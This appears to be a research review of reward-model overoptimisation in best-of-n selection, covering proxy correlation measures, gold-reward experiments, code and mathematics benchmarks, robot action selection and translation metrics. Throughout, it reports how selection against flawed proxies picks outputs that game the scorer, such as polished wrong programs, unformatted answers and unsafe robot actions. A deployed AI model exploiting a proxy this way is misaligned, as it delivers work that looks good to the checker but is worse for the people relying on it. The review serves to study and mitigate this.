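Pooled correlation nevertheless ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to generalise from, but a developer who used pooled correlation to choose among these would have chosen correctly and only mispredicted how much the chosen judge would help.

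Pooled correlation can also rise without improving selection. Landesberg fitted an increasing function that converts each judge's scores into predicted labels. This raised the pooled correlation by an average of 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. An increasing function never reverses the order of two scores, so it can affect the picks only through ties.

The gap between the two correlations is smaller when prompts differ less. On 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong, differences between prompts accounted for only 30% of the variance in the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was about 30%. These labels don't depend on another model's scores, so the weak selection in the main study probably didn't come only from GPT-5's scoring.

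Within-prompt correlation is still an incomplete guide to recovery. It was similar on two other datasets, 0.63 on RewardBench2 and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, but recovery was 87% on RewardBench2 with four candidates and 50% on HelpSteer2 with two. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes practically useful at a within-prompt correlation of 0.4, but limits this suggestion to data like those in the main study.

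The test closest to ordinary best-of-n drew all four answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. Pooled correlation was 0.70, within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and recovery was only 2.2%. The test had just 24 prompts, so by the same estimate as before, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. The recovery figure is therefore compatible with both no gain and the 29% that the normal model predicts.

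### Easy comparisons

Landesberg and Narayan's data include a fifth set of answers, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Landesberg left these out of the main results and then added them to see what would happen:

| Measure | Four similar answers | With the unhelpful answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled r | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Untied pairs ordered correctly | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

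The judge and its scores for the original answers were the same in both columns. It correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, and these pairs raised the averages. Adding more of them can raise the pooled correlation to 0.89 without changing how well the judge handles similar answers. The very bad translation systems at WMT inflated correlations in the same way.

Recovery does not avoid this problem. With five candidates, a random pick returns the unhelpful answer a fifth of the time, so just avoiding that answer counts as a large part of the possible gain. The recovery figure is correct for a developer whose model produces answers that bad one time in five. Most developers' candidates will be much closer together in quality, and they can get the right figure only by testing on outputs from the model they plan to use.

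Easy comparisons can be a problem even when ranking whole models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks that compare every model with a single fixed opponent. When the opponent was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, it beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the tau between the resulting ranking and the one from all possible pairings was 0.82. With Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength opponent, tau was 0.96.

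### Comparing whole models

Landesberg considers pooled correlation often suitable for comparing whole models to find which has the better average. Averaging over 5,000 prompts shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 70, but best-of-n makes a separate decision for each prompt, and each decision is subject to the full error.

The same kind of judge data worked well for ranking models, though it was weak for selecting answers. Landesberg and Narayan found that average raw scores put 90.9% of model pairs in the right order. Converting the scores to predicted labels, with an adjustment for answer length, raised this to 94.4%. But four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful model. If the scores always ordered those four correctly, accuracy on the other six was about 85% with raw scores and 91% after conversion. One of the six paired a model with a copy of itself, so there was almost no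 difference to detect.

Averaging does not remove a bias towards one model's style. The converted scores overrated the unhelpful model by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That model was bad enough to stay in last place, but an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

Agreement on which prompts are difficult also contributes little to comparing models that all answer the same prompts, because the difficulty cancels out. A more direct check is to correlate the models' average scores with their average quality, as WMT does for translation systems. That correlation doesn't show how well the scores select single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems translating into English and below 0.5 for single passages. The paper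 suggests that a metric like BLEU may penalise bad output but be unable to tell average output from good.

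## Best-of-n tested against gold rewards and checkable answers

To see whether quality eventually falls, researchers need far more than four outputs per prompt and a measure of true quality that is practical to apply to all of them. Some use a gold reward, and others use mathematics or programming tasks, where a computer can check each answer.

### The gold-reward experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. A 1.2-billion-parameter model generated the outputs. In each training pair, the researchers always labelled the output with the higher reward from the gold model as the preferred one, so the labels had none of the disagreement found among people.

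For each proxy, they plotted gold reward against d, the square root of best-of-n's KL divergence from the original model. One formula fitted the rise and fall:

gain in gold reward = d(α - βd).

Here α sets how fast selection helps at first, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. The authors think β mostly reflects outputs unlike those the proxy saw in training. As the proxies got larger, β shrank smoothly. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to write the outputs barely moved the peak.

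Under the formula, the gain from selection peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero, the level of a random pick, at twice that distance. The decline is slow relative to the number of draws, n. If the gain peaks at n = 100, 92% of it remains at n = 1,000, 56% at n = 60,000, and none at about n = 5 million.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and report that it predicted gold reward accurately. The formula can't hold at every n, because it predicts that gold reward falls without limit, and best-of-n can never return anything worse than the model's worst output.

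Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. Their proxies ordered 60% to 75% of validation pairs correctly, equivalent to a tau of 0.2 to 0.5. The overoptimisation therefore occurred with proxies whose overall agreement was only modest.

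### A 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They studied how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

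As M rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak gain grew roughly linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Returns diminish slowly on this curve, since the 500-fold increase in data tested raises √(log M) by 1.02 and another would raise it by 0.79.

The theory behind the formula treats the possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs and provide no information about the rest. The most that selection can do is find the best of the compared outputs that suit the prompt. If a share p of all outputs suits a given prompt, the gain is at most

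σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A KL divergence of K sets a second ceiling, σ√(2K), and the lower of the two ceilings applies. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n - 1, so n could grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the fit suggests. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variance, and its fit did not differ significantly from that of √(log M), although √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The results may therefore not apply to a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

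Neither the theory nor the fit shows how far quality falls after the peak. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, so more selection can never lower expected gold reward. Trained reward models have no such guarantee. Aouad and colleagues plot the full curves for proxies trained on four amounts of data, but they fit only the highest point of each curve and don't report the size of the fall. The curves are also least certain at their right-hand end, because the average at n = 8,192 depends on only 128 responses, the top-scored one for each prompt.

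### Sixty-five pairings of a reward model with a task

Real reward models and checkable answers give a more direct test. Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public dataset from 2024 with 32 responses to each prompt and scores from many reward models. The responses came from four language models, and the five tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions, and short Python programs (the MBPP+ benchmark). Pairing thirteen reward models with each task gave 65 pairings.

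For each pairing, they measured the tail excess, which is the share of correct answers among the four top-scored responses to a prompt minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts. A negative value means the top-scored answers are correct less often than the model's answers overall. The tail excess was negative in six pairings, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 |
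|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | -0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | -0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | -0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | -0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | -0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | -0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Of the 65, only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). With Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B, accuracy fell from the first extra draw. The evidence for the remaining two is weaker because their losses were not significant after correcting for the number of pairings tested.

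The other four tasks showed no negative values, but the test seems sensitive enough to have detected them. PPE also includes a deliberately crude scorer that rewards length, and that scorer's tail excess was negative on all five tasks.

The wrong programs that these six reward models scored highest looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more often had text outside the code block, and were slightly more likely to run without a syntax error and to define the requested function. They were less likely to contain repeated examples and test statements. These are associations, so they don't establish which features raised the scores.

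The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-RM-7B, the tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B, where the loss by n = 32 was about 1 point, and -0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, where the loss was about 18 points. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive tail excess on programs by some language models and a negative one on programs by others. A safe n for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and tasks.

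### Rank accuracy found the same failures

None of the six reward models had high rank accuracy on MBPP+. The highest value in the table is 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5, and four of the six did worse than guessing. A good overall ranking was therefore not hiding these failures, and anyone who had checked rank accuracy would have had good reason to reject all six models.

Yano and colleagues showed that going from one draw to two helps only if correct answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time, which means a rank accuracy above 0.5. In the table, the two reward models above 0.5 peaked at n = 2, and the four below it peaked at n = 1.

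Gui and colleagues tested how well each of the two measures predicts when limiting n will raise accuracy. For each pairing, they split the prompts into halves, chose a limit on n using one half, and checked whether it raised accuracy on the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test, for a total of 130 tests. The limit produced a statistically clear gain in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on science questions. Finally, they checked how well each measure, computed on the half used to choose the limit, identified these nine.

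The comparison used AUC, the probability that a measure gives a stronger warning for a randomly chosen test that gained than for one that did not. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't show that tail excess gives the better warning. With only nine gains, nearly all on one task, the comparison could not have detected a small advantage.

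The spread of the highest proxy rewards, which a developer can compute without checking any answers, had an AUC of 0.355. This is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the interval extends up to 0.589.

Tail excess is still useful because it indicates the range of n at which a failure matters. The top four of 32 responses, or the top eighth of the ranking, influence best-of-n most at around n = 8. The top two matter most at around n = 16 and the top eight at around n = 4. When Gui and colleagues widened the group from the top four to the top eight, tail excess for Eurus-RM-7B rose from -0.014 to +0.003. When they narrowed it to the top two, tail excess became negative for one more pairing, on science questions. Rank accuracy cannot show which values of n a failure affects because it gives one number for the whole ranking.

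Pools of 32 responses are too small to test for rarer failures. A defect confined to the top-scored 0.1% of responses would affect only about 3% of picks at n = 32, less than the margin of error of about 4 points for Eurus-RM-7B. The finding that failures were rare therefore applies only to n up to 32. It is also limited to language models and reward models from 2024 or earlier.

### Larger pools on mathematics problems

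Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and the easier GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. This gave eight best-of-n curves, one for each reward model on each benchmark. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the curves had a statistically clear fall by n = 256.

They then changed what the reward models saw while keeping the answers fixed. One reward model, Tulu-3 8B, failed clearly on MATH-500 when it saw the answer alone:

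| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Placeholder instead of the question | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Question from another problem | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |
| Answer alone | 0.581 | -0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |

Only the loss in the last row is statistically clear. In the second row, Tulu-3 8B did almost as well with the text "[Question omitted]" as with the real question, which does not fit the explanation that a reward model cannot judge an answer without its question. The answer-alone test also changed the chat format by presenting the answer as if the user had written it. The authors conclude that this change may account for some of the failure.

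Length bias does not explain it either. The answers that Tulu-3 8B scored highest in this test were shorter than the others and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

These tests also show that rank accuracy does not determine what happens at large n. On GSM8K, Tulu-3 8B had a rank accuracy of 0.569 when given only the answer, slightly lower than on MATH-500, but best-of-n accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from its peak. On MATH-500 with the wrong questions, a second reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, had a higher rank accuracy than Tulu-3 8B (0.639 against 0.613) but a lower tail excess, at +0.005. However, all these rank accuracies are poor, and the clearest real failure in this study came from a reward model that ranked badly overall.

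### Falling accuracy up to n = 512

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger declines. They generated answers with Llama 3.2 3B and mainly studied the open reward model OASST. On GSM8K, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

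This is strong evidence for claim (b), but formatting errors may explain part of the decline. The prompt told the model to put its final number after a special marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it did not follow this instruction. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score well above 1.7%. Most likely, many of the selected outputs contained no answer that the checker could read. A developer who needs the format still couldn't use these outputs, but a simple check would remove them before selection.

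Two smaller Skywork reward models also produced a rise and fall on GSM8K. Gui and colleagues had tested one of them on GSM8K with answers from Qwen2.5-7B and found a loss of only 0.7 points by n = 256, which was not statistically clear. The two studies differ in the model that wrote the answers, the prompts and the largest n. Like the results for Eurus-RM-7B, the comparison suggests that what a test finds about a reward model on one language model's outputs may not hold for another's.

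Hsu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a wider set of tests, which combined three language models with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions, with n up to 1,024. As n grew, accuracy under best-of-n typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

### Choosing actions for robots

Best-of-n can also select robot actions. Some robots use a vision-language-action model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The system can sample several short movements, predict the result of each, and carry out the one with the best predicted score. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 simulated tasks, using a physics simulator to make the predictions. They added errors to the predictions, such as noise in object positions or an arm that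 responds too strongly, and used the unaltered simulator as the gold standard.

Selection still helped overall. With no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of the tasks without breaking a safety rule. With n = 75, it completed 47.0% using flawed predictions and 49.8% using accurate ones. Selection also cut the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5% with accurate predictions, but only to 9.1% with flawed ones.

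The paper's title refers to declines in particular tasks. When the task was handing over a can of soda, the rate of safe completion fell from 50% (five of ten attempts) at n = 5 to 10% (one of ten) at n = 75. In a group of five tasks near human hands, it fell from 82% (41 of 50) at n = 30 to 70% (35 of 50) at n = 75. The authors chose these examples because they show the effect, and the samples are small. Falls of this size could easily occur by chance in a search through 60 tasks and three kinds of error.

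A separate analysis gives better evidence of how the errors do harm. In states saved from earlier runs, the authors picked the action with the highest task score among those the flawed simulator predicted to be safe. The number of picks that actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Some of this rise may be because the analysis probably included more states at n = 75. It left out states where no sampled action looked safe, and a larger sample is more likely to contain an action that does.

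### Limiting n or softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. Gui and colleagues tested a rule that keeps n at 32 unless the tail excess on one half of the prompts is negative. If it is negative, the rule uses whichever n from 1 to 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half. They measured the benefit on the other half.

They compared this limit with soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks an output other than the top-scored one. Their version picks an output at proxy percentile u with probability proportional to e^(λu). When λ is zero, every output is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-32. They chose λ on one half of the prompts as well.

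| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | Limit on n | Soft best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairings | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |
| The six with negative tail excess | 9.24 points | 9.16 points |

The differences between the two methods are too small to matter. In four of the six failing pairings, the best limit is n = 1, which ignores the reward model, and soft best-of-n can do the same by setting λ to zero. The gains in those six pairings, averaged over all 65, account for the whole average gain from the limit. Soft best-of-n must therefore have lost about 0.2 points on average in the other 59, where the rule mostly did not change n.

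Yano and colleagues propose a rule that, unlike both of these methods, does not need checked answers. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy rewards for a prompt and assumes that the one with the higher average contains the correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the rule estimates the n at which wrong answers start to score highest and stops there. The assumption would be wrong for a reward model that usually scores wrong programs higher than correct ones, as Starling-7B does on MBPP+. The estimated n is also very sensitive to small errors in the two widths.

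Hsu and colleagues also rely on scores alone. They compared soft best-of-n with a more pessimistic rule, under which an output's chance of selection grows in proportion to its proxy reward instead of exponentially. Soft best-of-n eventually lost accuracy, as ordinary best-of-n did. The pessimistic rule avoided this loss but stopped improving early. Their method, Best-of-Tails, chooses a point between the two rules for each prompt and becomes more pessimistic when many scores lie close to the maximum. It reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule without the later decline seen in soft best-of-n. Score spread worked poorly as a warning in PPE, which is a reason to test Best-of-Tails on new tasks before relying on it, although the measure of spread there was different.

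### Penalising uncertain scores

Another approach lowers the scores that are most likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the proxy reward. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems but used it on all three benchmarks. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

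| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the reward model was evidently contributing little there. Familiar answers are also more likely to follow the required format, which probably explains some of the gain.

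Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. They scored each output either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for their variance. Neither method showed overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the training labels wrong. A plain average of the five did overoptimise with the noisy labels, because one reward model that greatly overrates an output can still pull the average up. With noisy labels, the combined scores raised final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Neither method would detect an error that all five models share, because even the lowest score would be too high.

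For the robots, Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-n at four strengths with n fixed at 75. The best strength for each kind of error raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with noise in the positions of objects. Each figure comes from 600 attempts, so differences of four points are about one and a half standard errors, and picking the best of four strengths exaggerates the gains. The best strength also differed between the three kinds of error, so a developer would have to know which errors the predictions contain before choosing a strength.

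## Human judgments of the outputs a proxy selects

A gold reward only approximates human judgment, and computers can check answers for only some tasks. For summaries, translations and open questions, the direct test of a proxy is to have people judge the outputs it selects. Such tests are expensive, so few exist, and most cover only one or two values of n.

### Two early experiments

Two OpenAI experiments from the GPT-3 era began this work. They are dated because their language models and reward models were far weaker than current ones, but few later studies have had people judge as many selected outputs.

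In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. To measure overoptimisation, the researchers ran reinforcement learning against an early version of the reward model with different weights on the KL penalty, producing models that ranged from lightly to heavily optimised. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labelers' preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's predictions became "anti-correlated with human preferences".

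Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n with n up to 2,048, using either a reward model or ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. ROUGE had ranked about 57% of pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models in the same order as labelers, which corresponds to a tau of 0.14. If its errors were normally distributed, even a proxy this weak would help at every n, and the summary it scored highest out of 2,048 would beat a random one about 70% of the time. But the human judgments suggest that quality under ROUGE peaked early, at a much lower level than under the reward models, and then declined faster. Since ROUGE's overall agreement with labelers was already poor, this is not an example of a good overall ranking hiding failures among the top-scored outputs.

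The reward models may have held up better partly because of their training data. According to the paper, their final versions were trained on about 65,000 comparisons, and about 18% of these included a summary that an earlier reward model had picked by best-of-n, with n as high as 512. Labelers had therefore corrected some of the earlier versions' mistakes among their top-scored outputs.

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and writes answers with references. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred these picks to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time. With a perfect proxy and raters who made no mistakes, the figure would be 98%, and noise in the ratings accounts for part of the shortfall. Under the normal model, 68% corresponds to a correlation of about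 0.28 between the reward model's score and one rater's impression of an answer. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached 58%.

### Translations selected by a metric

Machine translation has richer human evidence, because researchers often pay professional translators to assess quality. Some metrics use only the source text and the translation, so choosing the highest-scoring of n translations is ordinary best-of-n. Other metrics compare a translation with a human one, which doesn't exist for new text. To select with these metrics, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples many translations as stand-ins for the human one and keeps the translation with the highest average score against them.

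Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and selected one with each of several metrics. They compared the results with beam search, the standard method at the time, which looks for the translation that the model considers most probable. For English to German, professional translators rated some of the outputs from 0 to 6:

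| Translation chosen by | COMET-QE-20 score | COMET-QE-21 score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Best-of-1,000 with COMET-QE-20 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Best-of-1,000 with COMET-QE-21 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

BLEURT is a neural metric that needs a reference translation, and the two COMET-QE metrics need none. The COMET-QE metrics had been the best of their kind in WMT's two most recent evaluations, so by the usual tests they were good proxies. Each gave its own picks a higher average score than a professional human translation, which scored 39.7 on the first metric and 11.4 on the second. Yet the raters judged both sets of picks worse than beam search output. Freitag and colleagues found that some of these picks contained crucial errors or had nothing to do with the source sentence. They suggest that MBR has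 some protection against such outputs, because a translation unlike all the others gets a low average score.

However, beam search is a demanding comparison, because a random sample from the model may be much worse than its beam-search translation. Nobody rated random samples, so the COMET-QE picks could have been better than those. Human raters also judged outputs only at n = 1,000, so the study can't show whether quality rose and then fell at smaller values of n.

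In a second evaluation, translators marked every error in a translation, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so lower totals are better. For English to German, beam search averaged 2.03. MBR with BLEURT cut that to 1.66, or to 1.57 with an older version of BLEURT, while MBR with YiSi, a metric based on the similarity of word meanings, raised it to 2.45. The differences were small for German to English, where beam search already averaged only 0.35.

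The benefit of BLEURT also depended on the model that wrote the translations. With a smaller translation model, selecting by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55. In the tests on Python programs, the benefit of reward models likewise depended on the model that wrote the programs.

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, had experts mark errors in translations that metrics had helped to select. For English to German, the selected translations were comparable in overall quality to those from the standard method, with fewer mistakes in formal and informal address but more wrongly chosen words. For English to Russian, selection roughly halved the number of wrongly chosen words.

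The most extensive of these human evaluations is less favourable to single metrics. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and scored them with eight metrics, some used only for certain languages. Raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and one rater judged all translations of a given passage. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

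Selection by a single metric generally did not improve the translations. In four of the 24 combinations of metric and language pair, the selected translations were significantly worse than the greedy ones, whereas chance alone would produce at most about one such result. The paper also breaks some ratings down by type of text, such as news or user reviews, with four types for English to German and three for Chinese to English. In all seven groups, translations picked by CometKiwi23-XXL, a metric that needs no reference translation, had more errors than the greedy ones, although most of the differences are small compared with the noise.

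Translations selected by a single metric were generally more fluent in the languages with the most training data, but less accurate in most language pairs. In one example, a seller says that an order has not gone out yet and can ship in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a fluent English sentence saying that the item was out of stock. The rater gave it 11 error points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation.

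Kovacs and colleagues got better results by ranking the 128 translations separately with each of several metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank. The translations chosen by their best combination had significantly fewer errors overall than those from greedy decoding. They suggest that different metrics overrate different bad translations, so a mistake by one metric is less likely to decide the choice. They also suggest that single metrics did better in earlier studies because older translation systems were less fluent, and metrics are good at picking fluent sentences.

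The paper reports Kendall's tau between metric scores and error ratings, but only for the translations that raters saw, most of which a metric had selected. For MetricX-QE, another metric that needs no reference, tau ranged from 0.05 for English to German to 0.29 for Chinese to English. Restriction of range and noise from single ratings would lower tau in such a group even for a sound metric, so the comparison with greedy decoding is better evidence of harm than these correlations.

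### Metrics that overrate their own selections

Researchers often evaluate selected outputs with a second metric to avoid paying for raters. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Kovacs and colleagues found that raters judged the translations MetricX-QE selected to be worse overall than greedy translations. But XCOMET-XXL, which wasn't used in the selection, scored the selected translations higher on average (84.4 versus 82.3), as did five other neural metrics.

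*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes Tower-v2, an entry in WMT's 2024 competition that used MBR with the COMET metric to choose its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. On English to Chinese, COMET's scores for Tower-v2 were higher, relative to human scores, than its scores for a system that had not used COMET.

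Switching metrics would not have corrected the ranking. For pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828, and three other neural metrics had between 0.820 and 0.822. Against the strongest rival systems in the competition, COMET's accuracy fell to 0.678 and the others' to about 0.65. These figures reflect both the difficulty of separating good systems and any bias towards selected outputs, so they don't measure the bias alone.

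Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction. They learn how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that no metric selected, then use that relationship to predict what the COMET scores of the selected translations should be. This raised accuracy against the strongest rivals only to 0.685. Related metrics overrate the same outputs, so the scores used to make the correction are also too high.

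The same problem can affect tests of reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers people should label. The resulting reward models pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models score the picks. This makes it easy to compare many training methods, but it would miss any preference that all the reward models share and people do not.

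### Answers of similar quality

*Artificial Hivemind* found that automatic scorers agreed less with people when responses were of similar quality. This result came from people's ratings of individual responses, with 15 responses for each of 50 prompts. Jiang and colleagues also showed people 500 pairs of responses, collected 25 judgments per pair, and kept the pairs that the most people called similar. For those pairs, the differences between the scores a model gave the two responses also correlated less with human preferences.

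Reward models should arguably give nearly equal scores to responses that people value equally. When the scores differ, training favours one kind of answer for no good reason and makes outputs more uniform. These differences do little harm in best-of-n on a single prompt, because the responses are equally good, but they matter more for a developer who wants varied answers.

The result for responses that divided the raters is less certain. The smallest group, the 2% with the most disagreement, contained only 15 responses, and a correlation across 15 points can easily be off by 0.25. It is also unclear whether the study used Spearman's correlation, as written in its captions, or Pearson's, as written in its text.

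The study did not test top-scored outputs, but its data would allow such a test. Each prompt has 15 rated responses, so one could compute the human-rated quality of best-of-n for every n up to 15, and Spearman's rho within each prompt, for all six reward models. With 50 prompts, the margin of error would be about 0.3 standard deviations of quality, which is small enough to detect a substantial gain but not a small decline.

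### What a fair test needs

The raters should be people whose labels did not train the proxy. Otherwise the proxy may learn their quirks, and they will then rate those quirks as quality. Stiennon and colleagues used the same pool of labelers to train the reward model and to evaluate the summaries. Their reinforcement-learned models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had, and adjusting for length cut the labelers' preference for the models' summaries by about five percentage points. Part of the measured improvement therefore came from a preference for longer summaries, which the reward model could have learned from the same labelers. *WebGPT* reports one comparison in which new raters with simpler instructions preferred the best-of-64 answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. But people wrote the Reddit answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of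 selection.

To isolate the effect of the proxy's selection, the test must include random outputs from the same model. Greedy or beam-search outputs are a useful second comparison, because a developer could use them instead of best-of-n. A proxy may select much better than chance while its selections are still worse than greedy outputs. In that case, the developer should stop using the proxy, even though its ranking is informative.

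Several values of n are necessary to tell a proxy that never helped from one that helped until n became too large. The main human tests compare as follows:

| Study | Values of n that people judged | Compared with | Ordinary agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Several, up to 2,048 | Human-written summaries | Pairwise: 57% for ROUGE |
| *WebGPT* | Up to 64 | Unselected answers | Pairwise, on answers from various models |
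| Freitag and colleagues | 1,000 | Beam search | None |
| Kovacs and colleagues | 128 | Greedy decoding | Tau, mostly on selected outputs |

Very few studies report both a rank correlation and human ratings of the selected outputs. None of these four studies gives Spearman's rho between the proxy and human ratings over random outputs for the same prompts. They show that selection can help or harm, but not how well rho would have predicted the outcome. Pombal and colleagues also point to a lack of the human evaluation data needed for such research.

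### Getting enough labels near the top

If a developer already has human labels on random outputs, most of them will be of little use for this test at best-of-64. Of 1,000 randomly sampled outputs, only about 16 lie in the top 1/64 of the proxy's ranking, which supplies 63% of the winners at n = 64.

The best-of-n identity makes the loss exact. To estimate V(n) from random outputs, each rating needs the weight n u^(n-1), which is tiny for most outputs and large for a few. By the usual formula for weighted averages, N random labels are then worth about

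N × (2n - 1) / n²

labels on actual best-of-n picks. For N = 1,000 and n = 64 this is 31. Matching the precision of 400 rated picks would take about 12,900 random labels.

Sampling by score avoids this waste. Suppose raters judge 250 random outputs and 250 outputs from each of best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. The total is still 1,000 labels, but about 230 of them now fall in the top 1/64 by score. Each group also gives a direct estimate of quality at its own n.

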